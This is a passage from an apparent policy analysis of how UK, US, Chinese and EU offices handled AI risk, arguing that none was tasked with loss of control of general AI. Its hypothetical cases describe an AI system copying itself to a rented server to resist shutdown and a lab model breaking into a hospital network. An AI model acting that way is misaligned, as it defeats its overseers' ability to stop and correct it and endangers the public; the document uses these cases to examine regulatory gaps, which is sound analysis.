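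Carrigan doubts that the agency's structure was the main problem. The revenue and safety staff worked largely apart, so revenue collection can't easily explain weak inspection. The leasing and safety staff did work closely together, but he attributes the priority on drilling mainly to politicians and a public who wanted more of it. A Cato Institute review of his later book adds that politicians had praised the agency not long before the spill. The new safety bureau's record also suggests that politics matters, since it tightened its well-control rules in 2016 and relaxed them in 2019, after a change of president.

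Separation has drawbacks too. The Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service in 1982 partly because two separate agencies had failed to coordinate their work on offshore oil. Biber thinks splitting an agency is of limited use when its tasks overlap, and discusses letting a second agency comment on the first one's decisions or block them. He also describes a 1970 law that required every federal agency to report on the environmental effects of its major projects. Several agencies hired biologists and other specialists to write the reports. In some places these specialists changed how their colleagues thought, but in others they worked far from the people making decisions. Biber calls the evidence on the law's success ambiguous, but the law is an example of a new task bringing new expertise into an existing office.

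Carrigan's comparison of 144 federal agencies is the best general evidence against combining regulation with other work. He used White House budget examiners' scores from 2002 to 2008, which rated out of 100 how well programmes met their goals. The 38 agencies that combined the two averaged 47.9, against 56.9 for the rest, and a similar gap remained after he allowed for funding and political leaning. But within the combined agencies, regulatory programmes scored about the same as other programmes (49.0 and 48.2), whereas we would expect them to score worse if the other work had been crowding out oversight. The study also compares different agencies at one time, so it can't show what happens when a government splits one. And because the examiners scored programmes against stated goals, an agency that never set a goal for some risk would lose no points for ignoring it.

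In the nuclear, aviation and offshore cases, somebody in or close to government had warned of the hazard, and the agency failed to act. These cases are therefore better evidence that promotional offices neglect warnings than that nobody in them thinks to ask about hazards.

### What governments counted in AI policy

The offices responsible for AI seldom had a dual mandate as clear as these. The Atomic Energy Commission had to license every civilian reactor, but Britain's Office for AI had no power to license or forbid anything. The AI offices did have growth targets, which are easy to find in their documents.

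The UK government's *AI Sector Deal* of 2018 combined £603 million of new money with £342 million from existing budgets, counting contributions from government, industry and universities. It also repeated an economy-wide target of raising research and development spending to 2.4 per cent of GDP by 2027. Jérôme Pesenti, Facebook's vice president for AI, was one of the four people who signed its introduction, and had co-led the review on which the deal was based. The deal listed company investments, including a planned London headquarters for 7,000 Google staff. In its press release, the UK government (2018) put the opportunity from AI at £232 billion by 2030, or 10 per cent of GDP.

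The deal did address safety and ethics. It included £93 million for robots and AI in extreme environments such as deep mines and nuclear sites, partly to make work there safer. This money was not for protecting people from AI itself. The deal also provided for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which was to advise on the ethical use of data, including for AI.

The UK government's progress report a year later, *AI Sector Deal* (2019), gives a better idea of what counted as success. It reported that venture capital for British AI companies had risen almost sixfold in five years, that Britain had a third of Europe's AI companies, and that 16 new training centres would produce 1,000 PhDs. Most of those five years came before the deal, so the deal can't explain much of the rise in venture capital. On ethics, the main achievement was that the new ethics centre existed and had reviews planned.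 Measuring growth by numbers and ethics by activities is roughly what Biber's theory predicts, although a published report doesn't show how superiors judged individual officials.

DG CONNECT, the European Commission's digital department, came closer to a true dual mandate than the British office did, because one strategy called for both investment in AI and an ethical and legal framework. The Commission used one investment figure, €20 billion, in several ways. Its April 2018 announcement, *Artificial intelligence*, called for public and private investment in AI research and innovation to rise by at least that amount by the end of 2020. Its factsheet *The pivotal role of research and innovation in artificial intelligence policy* gave the aim as a total of €20 billion a year by the same date, and elsewhere the Commission wrote of €20 billion a year over the next decade. Its own contribution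 was clearer, at €1.5 billion from its research programme for 2018 to 2020, an increase of 70 per cent.

China's 2017 plan had the most explicit industry targets. *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Zeng, 2020) reports that the plan aimed for a core AI industry worth 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. Eleven provinces then set 2020 targets that added up to 344 billion yuan, more than twice the national target. One widely cited estimate put the industry's size in 2019 at 57 billion yuan.

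Zeng argues that local governments competing for growth drove Chinese AI policy more than orders from Beijing did. These governments offered tax breaks, cheap rent and subsidies to attract the same companies and skilled workers, and one of his interviewees blamed GDP targets for "irrational competition". Some firms called themselves AI companies just to collect the subsidies. A local official competing for investment would have had little reason to raise a risk that might send investors to another province, though Zeng did not study what officials thought about risk.

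### Product safety and harms that have not happened

Growth ministries sometimes act against the companies they are supposed to help, which suggests that promoting an industry does not always lead a ministry to suppress warnings about it. In January 2018 Britain's business department, one of the two departments responsible for the Office for AI, set up an Office for Product Safety and Standards. In 2019 ministers said they intended to order Whirlpool to recall tumble dryers that could catch fire, and the company began a recall of up to 500,000 machines.

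Biber's theory can explain this. Fires are easy to count, and the product safety office had its own staff, whose success didn't depend on Whirlpool's sales. Victims and consumer groups were also complaining in public, so an official who ignored the problem had a good chance of being blamed. Product safety also partly supports growth, because people buy more from an industry they trust. Schiff found that American agencies treated AI ethics similarly, as a means to public trust and faster adoption. An AI office might therefore be willing to ask about biased hiring software or unsafe driverless cars. It would have less reason to ask whether companies should build the most capable systems at all, since a worrying answer could reduce investment.

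An office that promotes a technology can also study harms that have not yet happened. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission published an estimate that a severe accident at a large reactor could kill 3,400 people, although no such accident had occurred. Congress was preparing a law on liability for nuclear accidents and wanted a figure because private insurers were unwilling to cover the whole risk. In the mid-1960s a revision of the study pointed to even greater damage. The Commission was much less willing to release a worse estimate that might hurt the industry. It did not publish the revision, and the papers came out only in 1973.

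Before 2023, no legislature appears to have needed a comparable estimate for AI to pass a law. Nuclear engineers could also use physics to estimate roughly what a melting core might release, while officials in 2019 had no accepted way to estimate the likelihood or scale of a loss of control over AI. An office devoted to safety would have had the same difficulty, although looking for a method could have been part of its job.

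## Defining general AI out of scope: United States guidance from 2016 to 2022

In 2016 the White House asked what would show that the risk from general AI was getting closer, a question officials can ask even when they can't estimate the risk. In 2020 its budget office told regulators to concentrate on narrow AI, which few people feared losing control of. This didn't forbid regulators from asking about general AI, but it gave busy officials a good reason to leave the question to some other exercise, and there may not have been one.

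### The White House report of October 2016

The National Science and Technology Council is the White House committee that coordinates science policy across departments. In May 2016 it set up a subcommittee on AI with members from seven White House offices and 20 departments and agencies, including the Defense Department and the Central Intelligence Agency. The White House science office co-hosted five public workshops, including one on safety and control, and collected 161 responses to a request for information. That October the White House published the results as the council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

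The Council took general AI to mean a system that could match people at every kind of cognitive task. It accepted what it saw as the consensus among private-sector experts, that nobody would build one for at least decades. The covering letter called general AI "very unlikely" within 20 years. The evidence in the report was less settled. In a footnote, the Council put expert estimates anywhere from 2030 to centuries away, and it cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought general AI at least 50 per cent likely by 2040.

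The Council described a scenario in which machines design ever more intelligent successors until people lose control of their future or die out. It concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that the government should do almost the same things in the near and medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It should tackle the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused, and fund research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. The Council added that harmful superintelligence deserved some attention as a precaution, but should not be the main driver of policy.

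So the Council considered the question and answered it. Its argument works well for some policies but less well for others. Research on making systems behave as intended could help with both a faulty photo-labelling program and a superintelligence. But someone who thought a company might lose control of an AI system within a few decades would want the government to know which companies were building such systems and to have decided which department would respond, and work on privacy or biased sentencing software would not achieve either.

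The Council partly met this objection. It recommended that its AI subcommittee watch for milestones toward general AI and report on them regularly to senior officials. It also wanted the government to monitor progress abroad, and companies to warn officials when a milestone was likely soon. Researchers at the workshops had suggested several milestones, including a robot that could do the full range of housework as well as a person, and a single method that could do jobs that had required several. Another was transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to others. For example, a model trained to translate English into Spanish might quickly learn to write poetry in Russian.

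This came close to giving somebody the job, but the subcommittee was supposed to notice a milestone, and nobody had to plan what the government would do when one arrived. The subcommittee could also decide whether to tell the public, so a lack of published milestone reports would be weak evidence that it did no monitoring. The administration that wrote the report left office three months later.

Some of the people most worried about general AI welcomed the outcome. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, had submitted evidence, and its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the outcome "very promising". The Council had noted that many people compared the promise of AI to that of mobile computing, but *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016), by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard,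 called the evolution of the human brain a better comparison. Hibbard suspected that officials knew this and were trying not to alarm the public. If so, general AI was closer to a forbidden subject than an unassigned one, but officials trying to avoid alarm would probably have left out the passage on human extinction.

### The budget office's memorandum and its draft

President Trump's Executive Order 13859 of February 2019 made American scientific, technological and economic leadership in AI a matter of government policy. It also required the budget office, in its guidance for regulators, to consider ways of reducing barriers to the use of AI while protecting civil liberties, privacy and security. The office's director, Russell Vought, signed the resulting memorandum, M-21-06, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020), on 17 November 2020. It was addressed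 to every executive department and agency, including the independent regulators, but covered only AI developed and deployed outside the federal government.

In a draft released in January 2020, Vought placed "more theoretical applications" of strong or general AI "beyond the scope of this Memorandum". He described these as AI that may be sentient or conscious, that can work across many fields at or above human level, or that can improve its own general abilities to that level. An "or" joined the three features, so the draft seems to have excluded a system that could improve itself in this way even if nobody thought it conscious.

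The final memorandum omits that sentence. Vought kept the one before it, which states that the guidance "focuses on" narrow AI. He gave no reason for the deletion.

The budget office narrowed the scope itself. Both versions use the broad definition of AI that Congress passed in 2018, which covers systems that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, systems designed to think or act like a human, and software agents that pursue goals by planning and acting. General AI would easily fit any of these categories.

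It is hard to say how much the deletion mattered. Under the draft, an official who raised general AI could expect her superiors to tell her that it was outside the exercise. She could raise it under the final text, but her task was already about something else, and she would not be rewarded for adding to it.

Vought made other changes between January and November, some favoring caution and others favoring adoption. He added public health, safety and security to the list of things that AI might put at risk. He also added a warning that excessive precaution could undermine America's position as the global leader in AI, and a presumption that regulators should permit an application that lowers risk overall. Crowell & Moring's *The Government's Momentum in Ensuring Dominance in AI Continues* (2020), an alert the law firm sent to clients two days after the guidance was published, described innovation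 as the government's top priority, although Vought had called it "a high priority".

The best evidence that the budget office considered loss of control is an appendix to the final memorandum. In it, Vought warned that when people delegate decisions to AI, it may pursue the goals they set in ways they did not intend. This is the basic worry behind research on value alignment. For higher-risk applications, he told agencies to consider what "capability control methods" were available if a system failed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used the same phrase in *Superintelligence* (2014) for ways of limiting what a superintelligent machine can do. Someone involved in the drafting may have known that literature, although the phrase is ordinary enough to have arisen independently. But Vought told agencies that existing approaches to risk were still relevant, and he made none of them responsible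 for the cases where those approaches would fail.

### A loss of control under the memorandum's tests

Suppose that in 2021 an American company is training a general-purpose system to carry out long software projects by itself. During a test, the system copies itself to a rented server when its operators try to shut it down. The operators delete the copy, but an engineer warns the government that a more capable version might escape. That week, another company reports that its driverless truck sometimes fails to detect motorcycles. Officials turn to M-21-06 to decide what to do about each case.

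Agencies first have to assess how a new rule would affect innovation and growth. Vought told them to avoid rules that "needlessly" hamper either, which leaves room for a rule against a serious danger. He preferred narrow rules aimed at specific, identifiable risks. A regulator could write such a rule for the truck by requiring a test with motorcycles. The obvious rule for the other company is to stop building more capable systems until it can reliably shut them down, but its lawyers would call this the kind of precaution that Vought told agencies to avoid.

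The officials must also compare the AI with whatever it would replace. A self-driving truck would replace a human driver, and the Council's 2016 report put the death rate with human drivers at about one per 100 million vehicle miles. The general-purpose system would replace a team of programmers, who can't copy themselves to a server in another country. The comparison counts against the AI on this one point, so officials could in principle detect the danger with a cost-benefit test.

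The difficulty is estimating the probability. If losing control of the system would cost 10 trillion dollars, a chance of one in 10,000 gives an expected cost of one billion dollars, and a chance of one in a million gives ten million. The larger figure might justify an expensive rule and the smaller one probably wouldn't, but no agency in 2021 could have defended either. Vought allowed agencies to describe in words any benefit or cost that they couldn't quantify, but officials would still have had to weigh a description of an unprecedented disaster against estimates of jobs and investment.

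The case would probably never get that far. Vought told agencies to consider the risks of activities "within their jurisdiction". The highway safety regulator has authority over the truck and can order a recall. The other company has sold no product, carried no passengers and treated no patients. Prosecutors could act if its system broke into somebody's computers, and the Federal Trade Commission could act if the company deceived consumers. But no agency had the job of checking whether a developer could control a system it was still training. Vought provided for coordination between agencies, but the formal procedure starts when an agency has drafted a significant regulation, and no agency would have drafted one here.

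This makes the definition of AI less important than it appears. Agencies can't regulate beyond the powers Congress gives them, whatever a memorandum says about narrow AI. The phrase about jurisdiction summarises a 1993 executive order on regulation. The engineer would have received the same replies to the warning even if the budget office had also deleted the word "narrow".

The office could have asked agencies to report dangers that none of them had the power to address, but it did not. Its template for their plans had five parts: laws authorising them to regulate AI, information they already collected, AI applications under their authority, rules that held back AI, and regulations they were planning. An agency could list a rule that obstructed an AI company, but the template had no place for a hazard that no rule covered. The Department of Energy replied on its *M-21-06* (2021) page, posted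 three months after the deadline, that it had "no information in response". The department runs America's nuclear weapons laboratories, but because the template covered the regulation of private companies, the reply doesn't show whether scientists there had thought about dangerous AI. It does show how little the exercise could reveal. The large majority of agencies appear to have filed no plan. The deadline fell four months into a new presidency, which may partly explain why agencies reported so little.

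The budget office applied most of these tests to regulation of every kind, because its job is to review rules for their costs and benefits. The science office, which advises presidents on new technology, had helped to ask in 2016 what general AI might do. This difference is what we would expect if an office's remit shapes its questions, but the comparison is rough. The president had changed, one document was a survey and the other an instruction, and the executive order required the budget director to consult the head of the science office.

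### The National AI Initiative Act of 2020

Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act as part of a defence bill that became law on 1 January 2021. The Act's own definition of AI is not limited to narrow systems. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), the chapter containing most of the Act, lists four purposes: American leadership in AI research, world leadership in trustworthy AI, a workforce ready for AI, and coordination of research among civilian, defence and intelligence agencies.

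The Act gave the coordinating office in the White House four duties: to support two committees, act as a point of contact on federal AI work, consult the public, and help agencies use the results of the research. The White House's launch announcement described the job more broadly, as overseeing and implementing the national AI strategy. Neither description required the office to assess the dangers of advanced AI, track what companies were building, or prepare for an accident. The Act didn't prevent its staff from studying these things, but they had a full list of other work.

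One of the two committees, the National AI Advisory Committee, had a wider brief. Congress asked it for advice on 13 subjects. The third was the state of the science, "including progress toward artificial general intelligence", and the tenth was whether the initiative dealt adequately with safety, security, ethics and other concerns. American law had therefore assigned a committee the question of how close general AI was almost two years before the release of ChatGPT made that question common, which is an exception to the claim that nobody had the task.

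It was a limited exception. The committee could only advise, and the U.S. Code placed general AI under scientific progress and did not require the committee to consider its possible consequences. The commerce secretary chose the members, but the Commerce Department didn't appoint any until April 2022, more than a year after the Act. By then, the one-year deadline for the committee's first report had passed.

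The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, received the task most directly concerned with risk. The U.S. Code directs it to develop standards and guidelines for trustworthy AI, support ways of testing for bias, and support a framework for reducing risk when organisations deploy AI. The Code also required NIST to work on a "voluntary risk management framework" within two years. NIST released the framework in January 2023. It advises organisations on how to find and manage the risks of their own systems. It also goes further than the earlier history might suggest, stating that where catastrophic risks are present, developers should safely stop development and deployment until they can manage them.

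Companies were free to ignore this advice. Congress hadn't asked the institute to inspect AI systems, judge whether a particular one was too dangerous to build, or say which department should step in if a developer refused to stop. Measurement agencies rarely do such things, and the institute depends on companies' cooperation to write good standards, so it might not have wanted the power. Voluntary guidance can become more binding later. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations* describes state legislatures pointing AI developers towards the institute's framework. The U.S. House of Representatives' *To require Federal agencies to use the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2026) is a bill that would make the framework mandatory for those agencies, which suggests they didn't already have to use it.

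### Was it reasonable to leave general AI out?

There is a good case for the budget office's decision to leave general AI out of M-21-06. The memo was for regulators who already had powers over cars, medicines and loans, and in 2020 there was no general AI for them to regulate. American courts can strike down a rule that an agency fails to support with evidence, so a rule for a machine that nobody had built might well have failed in court. The draft's talk of sentience could have drawn regulators into a philosophical dispute with little bearing on safety. The Council had also argued in 2016 that work on present problems was the best preparation for later ones, and M-21-06 asked agencies to do that work.

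This seems mostly right as a defence of one memorandum. It doesn't explain why nobody with the power to act was given responsibility for the rest of the subject, but that was a decision for the president and Congress more than for the budget office.

The defence also assumes that all existing AI systems were narrow, which was becoming doubtful by late 2020. In May of that year, between the draft and the final memorandum, OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model that could translate, answer questions and write verse without separate training for each. GPT-3 did many of these things badly and was nowhere near the Council's definition of general AI, but it already existed and wasn't confined to one field. It also looked a good deal like the 2016 transfer-learning milestone that a White House subcommittee was supposed to be watching for. M-21-06 did not provide for telling regulators if one of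 those milestones was reached.

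## Legal competence: what the EU could regulate under its internal-market power

The European Union can legislate only on subjects where its member states have given it the power by treaty, and lawyers call this power *legal competence*. Every EU law opens by citing the treaty article that authorises it, and the EU's Court of Justice can annul a law that is based on the wrong article.

No article of the EU treaties mentions AI. Marusvić points out in *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights* that the member states last amended the treaties in 2009 and gave the EU no express power over digital technology. The Commission therefore based most of its AI law on a broader article, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 114 lets the EU harmonise national laws to establish the internal market or make it work better. The internal market is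 the area where goods, services, people and capital can move freely between member states.

Officials who draft a law under Article 114 have to show that it will help the internal market, so they have reason to look for problems that hamper trade. Losing control of an AI system that nobody sells is hard to describe as an obstacle to trade. This might explain why the Commission's proposal for an AI Act, published in April 2021, had no rules aimed at that danger.

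### The Tobacco Advertising test

The leading case on the limits of Article 114 concerns a 1998 EU ban on almost all tobacco advertising and sponsorship. The EU relied mainly on the article's predecessor to pass the ban. The treaty expressly barred the EU from harmonising national laws to protect health, and Germany argued that the ban was really a health law.

The European Court of Justice, in *Judgment of the Court of Justice, Germany v Parliament and Council* (2000), annulled the ban. It held that the article gives the EU no general power to regulate the internal market. A law must "genuinely have as its object" better conditions for that market, which it can achieve in two ways:

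- It can remove obstacles to free movement, or prevent future obstacles that are likely to arise as national laws diverge.
- It can remove distortions of competition, provided they are appreciable.

The judges found that a common rule for magazines could have kept trade in them open, because magazines cross borders and member states were increasingly restricting tobacco advertising. But banning tobacco advertising in cinemas, or on ashtrays and parasols in cafés, did nothing to help trade in those things. The law also let member states adopt stricter rules and did not guarantee that products complying with it could circulate freely.

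The Court held that the EU may use the market article even when public health is "a decisive factor" in its choices, as long as the law also meets the market conditions, so the ban's health motive was not the reason Germany won. The EU later passed a narrower ban, and the European Court of Justice (2006) dismissed Germany's challenge to it. The article can also support a complete ban on a product. In 2004 the Court upheld a ban on selling snus, a tobacco placed under the lip, in every member state except Sweden.

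A 2015 ruling on the trade in seal products made the test easier to meet. As Marusvić explains, the Court decided that a law's preamble need only describe the general situation that led to it. The EU doesn't have to list the member states whose rules are causing the problem.

### How the 2021 proposal met the test

The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the AI proposal follows the Court's test closely. The Commission's digital department, which drafted the proposal, argued that some member states were already considering national AI rules, and that different rules would split the market and leave companies unsure which applied to them. The preamble put the functioning of the internal market first, and described health, safety and fundamental rights as public interests that the law would also protect. It stated that member states could not restrict AI systems further unless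 the regulation explicitly allowed it, which addressed one of the faults the Court had found in the tobacco law.

The Commission named no country in this argument, and after the seal ruling it didn't need to. Marusvić concludes that the Commission was relying only on future obstacles to trade, since governments were still exploring national rules and these had not yet distorted competition.

If the Commission had proposed a separate law requiring companies to check whether a powerful AI system could escape their control, it would have had to show that national rules on this were likely to diverge. No member state appears to have been planning such a rule in 2021, so there was little divergence to prevent. The EU can use its power to harmonise national laws most easily on subjects that some national governments have already taken up, so it will find it harder to act first on a danger they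 have all overlooked.

This is probably the best argument that competence limited the Commission's questions, but the Commission could have avoided the problem by putting the requirement into its general law on AI, for which it had better evidence that national rules would diverge.

### Police cameras, armies and intelligence agencies

Some of the proposal fitted Article 114 badly. The Commission wanted to restrict police use of live face recognition in public places, which is not a commercial activity. The Commission therefore based these restrictions on Article 16, which lets the EU make rules on the protection of personal data. Denmark and Ireland have special arrangements under the treaties for police and judicial matters, so restrictions based on Article 16 would not have bound the Danish police, and would have bound the Irish police only in some circumstances.

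The proposal did not cover AI developed or used exclusively for military purposes. The European Commission explained in the preamble that such uses belong to the EU's common foreign and security policy, which has its own treaty rules and in which governments usually decide unanimously. The regulation would still have covered a system sold to both armies and hospitals, but the drafters could not have used it to control AI in nuclear command or in purely military weapons.

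The 2021 text did not exclude national security from its scope, but another treaty article makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Smuha and Yeung note in *The European Union's AI Act* that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added an explicit exception to its version in December 2022. Without that exception, a company building AI for an intelligence agency might have faced the argument that the Act applied to it. In October 2020 the Court had ruled that EU privacy law still applied when governments ordered telecoms companies to hand over data for national security.

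### Duties that depend on sale and purpose

Under the proposal, a company's duties began when it did one of three things with an AI system:

- *Placing it on the market* meant supplying it in the EU for the first time as part of a business, whether or not anyone paid.
- *Putting it into service* meant supplying it for its first use, either to somebody else or for the company's own use.
- *Using it* meant operating it for anything other than personal, non-professional activity.

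A provider's duties depended mainly on the AI system's *intended purpose*, the use the provider described in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), a web page introducing the plan, describes the aim as addressing the "risks of specific uses of AI". A system was high-risk if it was a safety component of a product that already needed an outside inspection, such as a lift or a medical device, or if its use appeared on a list covering eight areas, including education, hiring and policing. The provider of a high-risk system had to manage its risks, test it, keep records and make sure a person could stop it. Providers of most other systems had few duties or none.

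The drafters put AI that helps run roads and supplies of water, gas and electricity on the high-risk list because a failure could endanger lives "at large scale". But they classified these systems by the job they did, so a system with no such job was not high-risk, however capable it was.

The Commission could add uses to the list without a new law, but only within the eight areas. A new use also had to be at least as risky as those already listed, judged by the severity and probability of harm. Officials had to consider how many people a system might harm, which would favour including a catastrophic risk. But they also had to consider whether the system had already caused harm or raised significant concerns, as shown by reports or documented allegations. In 2021, little evidence of this kind existed about the loss of control of advanced AI.

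Article 114 helps to explain why the duties began with sale or use, but not why they depended on intended purpose. The Commission took that idea from product safety law. Under the EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, which rests on the same article, a company generally can't manufacture or sell a substance in quantity until it has registered the substance with information about its hazards. The Commission could have proposed something similar for AI, with duties based on what a system could do.

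### A model that never leaves the laboratory

Suppose the 2021 text had become law unchanged. A company in Lyon trains a very capable general model that can write software, plan experiments and help design other AI systems. The company doesn't sell the model or offer it to anyone outside, but its own researchers use it for AI research.

The regulation would probably apply to the company. The model fits the broad definition of an AI system, and the company is a user because it operates the model professionally in the EU. It may also be a provider, since putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. Its lawyers could reply that the definition requires use "on the Union market" and that a private laboratory isn't a market. The 2021 text had no general exemption for research, so a good deal could depend on that phrase. In practice, though, the company would have almost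 nothing to do:

| Part of the 2021 text | Does it affect the company? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation of people | Only if staff used the model in this way | The bans covered use as well as sale |
| Bans on social scoring and live face recognition | No | They applied to public authorities and police work |
| Risk management, testing and human oversight | No | AI research was not a high-risk use |
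| Registration in an EU database | No | Only listed high-risk systems had to be registered |
| Reports of serious incidents | No | The duty fell on providers of high-risk systems |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | Hardly | The researchers already know |
| Codes of conduct | Only if it chose to join one | The codes were voluntary |

If the company used the same model to rank job applicants, the model would become high-risk, and the company would need a risk management system and a way for staff to stop the model. But no new duty would apply if the researchers asked it to design a more capable successor.

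Suppose the model breaks into a hospital's network during an experiment, and staff cut the connection before anyone is hurt. The proposal's definition of a serious incident included one that "might have led" to a death, so this near miss would count. But the company would not have to report it, because the model isn't high-risk. The Commission also wanted national authorities to be able to step in when AI created unexpected risks, though it described this as a power over systems already on the market. An authority might argue that the company's own use of the model was enough for the power to apply. But it would first have to find out that the model existed, and the company would have no duty to tell it.

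If the company offered the model to the public, it would clearly be engaging in trade and placing the model on the market. The model still would not be high-risk unless the company intended it for one of the listed uses. The list of uses therefore explains more of this gap than the limits of Article 114 do.

The EU had regulated dangerous laboratory work before. In 1990 it adopted a directive on releasing genetically modified organisms into the environment, using the treaty's internal-market article as the legal basis. On the same day it used the environment article to adopt a directive on work with modified micro-organisms in closed laboratories and factories. Lawmakers apparently thought market law was a poor fit for work in a closed laboratory, but they could still regulate it under another article.

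A legal basis would have been harder to find for AI. The environment article also covers human health, but using it for software that escapes its developers' control would have stretched its meaning. Another article lets the EU help member states prepare for disasters but forbids it to harmonise their laws on this. Article 352 lets the EU pursue its goals when no other article gives it the power, but every national government has to agree. A law on the Lyon laboratory was therefore possible in principle, though much harder to pass than one on AI products.

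### Product safety and fundamental rights

Most legal criticism of the proposal, and of the Act that followed, concerns individual rights. Smuha and Yeung argue that the Commission put a competitive European market for AI ahead of fundamental rights and democracy. It proposed to regulate AI much like toys and radio equipment, although an AI system can be part of a much larger social arrangement. Providers would check most listed systems themselves, and the people subjected to those systems would gain no new rights. Smuha coordinated the Commission's expert group on AI and Yeung was a member, so they had seen the Commission set aside some of the group's advice.

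Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, describe the final Act as a hybrid of product safety and rights protection, and warn that the combination can fail if it ignores the structural differences between them. For example, a safety engineer might accept a small error rate in a program that screens job applicants if it works well overall. But if the program rejects one woman because of her sex, it violates her rights, however well it works for other applicants.

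Almada and Petit attribute some of the Act's difficulties to institutional path dependence, the tendency of institutions to keep using familiar methods. This is close to the argument about ownership, but it concerns habits rather than legal limits. A department that has spent years writing product rules may keep writing them even when the treaties would allow other approaches.

Marusvić is more sympathetic to the use of Article 114. She thinks the EU now uses it to build a regulated market that includes public interests such as fundamental rights. She also explains why the article could be a weak basis for the Act: protecting rights might be the real purpose and harmonisation only incidental. In the tobacco case, however, the Court accepted that a law could have market aims alongside another decisive motive. A challenger would probably have to show that the AI rules did as little for trade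 as the ban on branded ashtrays. This seems difficult, because companies sell AI systems across borders.

Catastrophic AI risk fits awkwardly into both legal traditions, because product safety officials usually start with a product and its purpose, and rights lawyers with a person who has been wronged. Neither has an obvious place to start when an AI system has a dangerous ability that nobody has used yet.

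### Systemic risk under the same article

The main objection to blaming competence is that Article 114(3) requires the Commission to aim for a high level of protection in proposals on health and safety. The Court relied on the equivalent paragraph in the tobacco case, and a disaster that killed thousands of people would plainly be a health and safety matter. The Commission also needed competence only to legislate. It could study loss of control of AI, or ask experts to, without first showing that the subject affected trade.

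The final AI Act of 2024 makes this objection much stronger. It rests on Articles 114 and 16, as the 2021 proposal did, but includes rules for *general-purpose AI models*, which can perform many different tasks. Smuha (2025) explains in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* that the first draft left these models out and that the EU added them because generative AI spread, especially after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If a model poses a "systemic risk", its provider must evaluate it, test how it responds to attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

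Lawmakers defined systemic risk partly by its impact on the EU market, which kept the link with Article 114. In the preamble they mentioned chemical and biological weapons, models that copy themselves, and problems of human control. They presumed that a model posed systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A provider's duties could now depend on how powerful its model was, even if the model had no particular intended purpose.

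The relevant treaty articles had not changed since 2021, so they can't have prevented the Commission from proposing similar duties then. The Court might find some of these duties too remote from trade, but it doesn't appear to have ruled on them. Legal competence explains the form of the rules better than it explains why the question wasn't asked.

The company in Lyon would still be largely outside the law. The final Act exempts AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, and most research and testing before a system reaches the market. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a later amendment based on Article 114 alone, takes a similar approach. It bans AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent, but its preamble leaves companies free to develop the technical ability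 to generate images. That is sensible for image generators, which do most of their harm when people use them, but less reassuring for a model that might escape from its developers, because the danger could begin before the company has sold anything.

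## The Commission's digital directorate and its rivals

The treaties limited what the EU could put into law, but they let the European Commission choose which of its departments would write the draft. On most subjects, only the Commission can propose an EU law. The European Parliament and the Council can amend or reject a proposal, but they start from the Commission's text, so the department that drafts it has considerable influence.

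The Commission gave AI to its Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), the department that handles telecoms, online services, media and digital research. The directorates-general for justice and for the internal market also had plausible claims to parts of the subject, as did several committees of the Parliament. These offices had different remits but worked on the same law, so we can compare them.

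### From robots to AI policy

DG CONNECT and its predecessor funded AI research long before anyone in Brussels proposed to regulate it. According to the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), EU research programmes had funded AI since 2004, mainly for robotics. For 2014 to 2020, the Commission set aside up to €700 million for robotics, and its private partners added €2.1 billion. Projects included a weeding vehicle that reduces the need for pesticides and a robotic prosthesis for amputees. By the time AI became a political subject, DG CONNECT had staff who knew the laboratories and the companies.

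AI also reached DG CONNECT through the digital single market, the EU's programme for removing national barriers to online trade and data. In a May 2017 review of the programme, the Commission said Europe should aim to lead in AI. That October, the heads of government asked it for a European approach to AI. The Commission decided to coordinate national AI plans through a forum it already ran for countries digitising their industries.

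The DG CONNECT directorate that drafted the AI Act was also responsible for robotics, microchips, photonics and the digitisation of industry. In 2022, while the Parliament and the Council were still working on the AI proposal, the directorate was working on a law to expand European chip production. Its officials had no reason to oppose safety rules, but they spent much of their time with people who wanted to build or sell the technology.

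### The April 2018 communication

In its 2018 communication, the Commission listed four kinds of risk: safety, liability, security against criminals and attacks, and bias or discrimination. It asked whether existing law was adequate for robots that act in ways nobody foresaw when they entered service. It didn't compare alternative policies. It promised voluntary ethics guidelines and a review of safety and liability rules.

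Smuha and Yeung offer two reasons why the Commission resisted new legislation at this stage. The EU's data protection regulation was only just taking effect, so officials could hardly call it outdated, and industry was warning that regulation would push Europe further behind the United States and China.

The drafters had probably come across the idea of catastrophic AI risk. They cited the Asilomar AI Principles in a footnote as an example of work on ethics. Researchers and the non-profit Future of Life Institute drew up these principles in 2017, and one principle calls for planning against catastrophic and existential risks.

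The Commission also promised to measure what AI systems could do. Its in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre, took on this work and in 2020 published a study that rated AI technologies by how close they were to practical use and how general they were. Officials watching for general AI would have wanted similar information, but the study focused mainly on when technologies would be ready to use, and the AI Act's drafters didn't base any duties on generality.

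### Longer-term concerns in the expert group's guidelines

The High-Level Expert Group that wrote the guidelines had 52 members, about half from industry and the rest from universities and civil society. DG CONNECT supported the group's work, and people sent comments on its draft to a DG CONNECT address.

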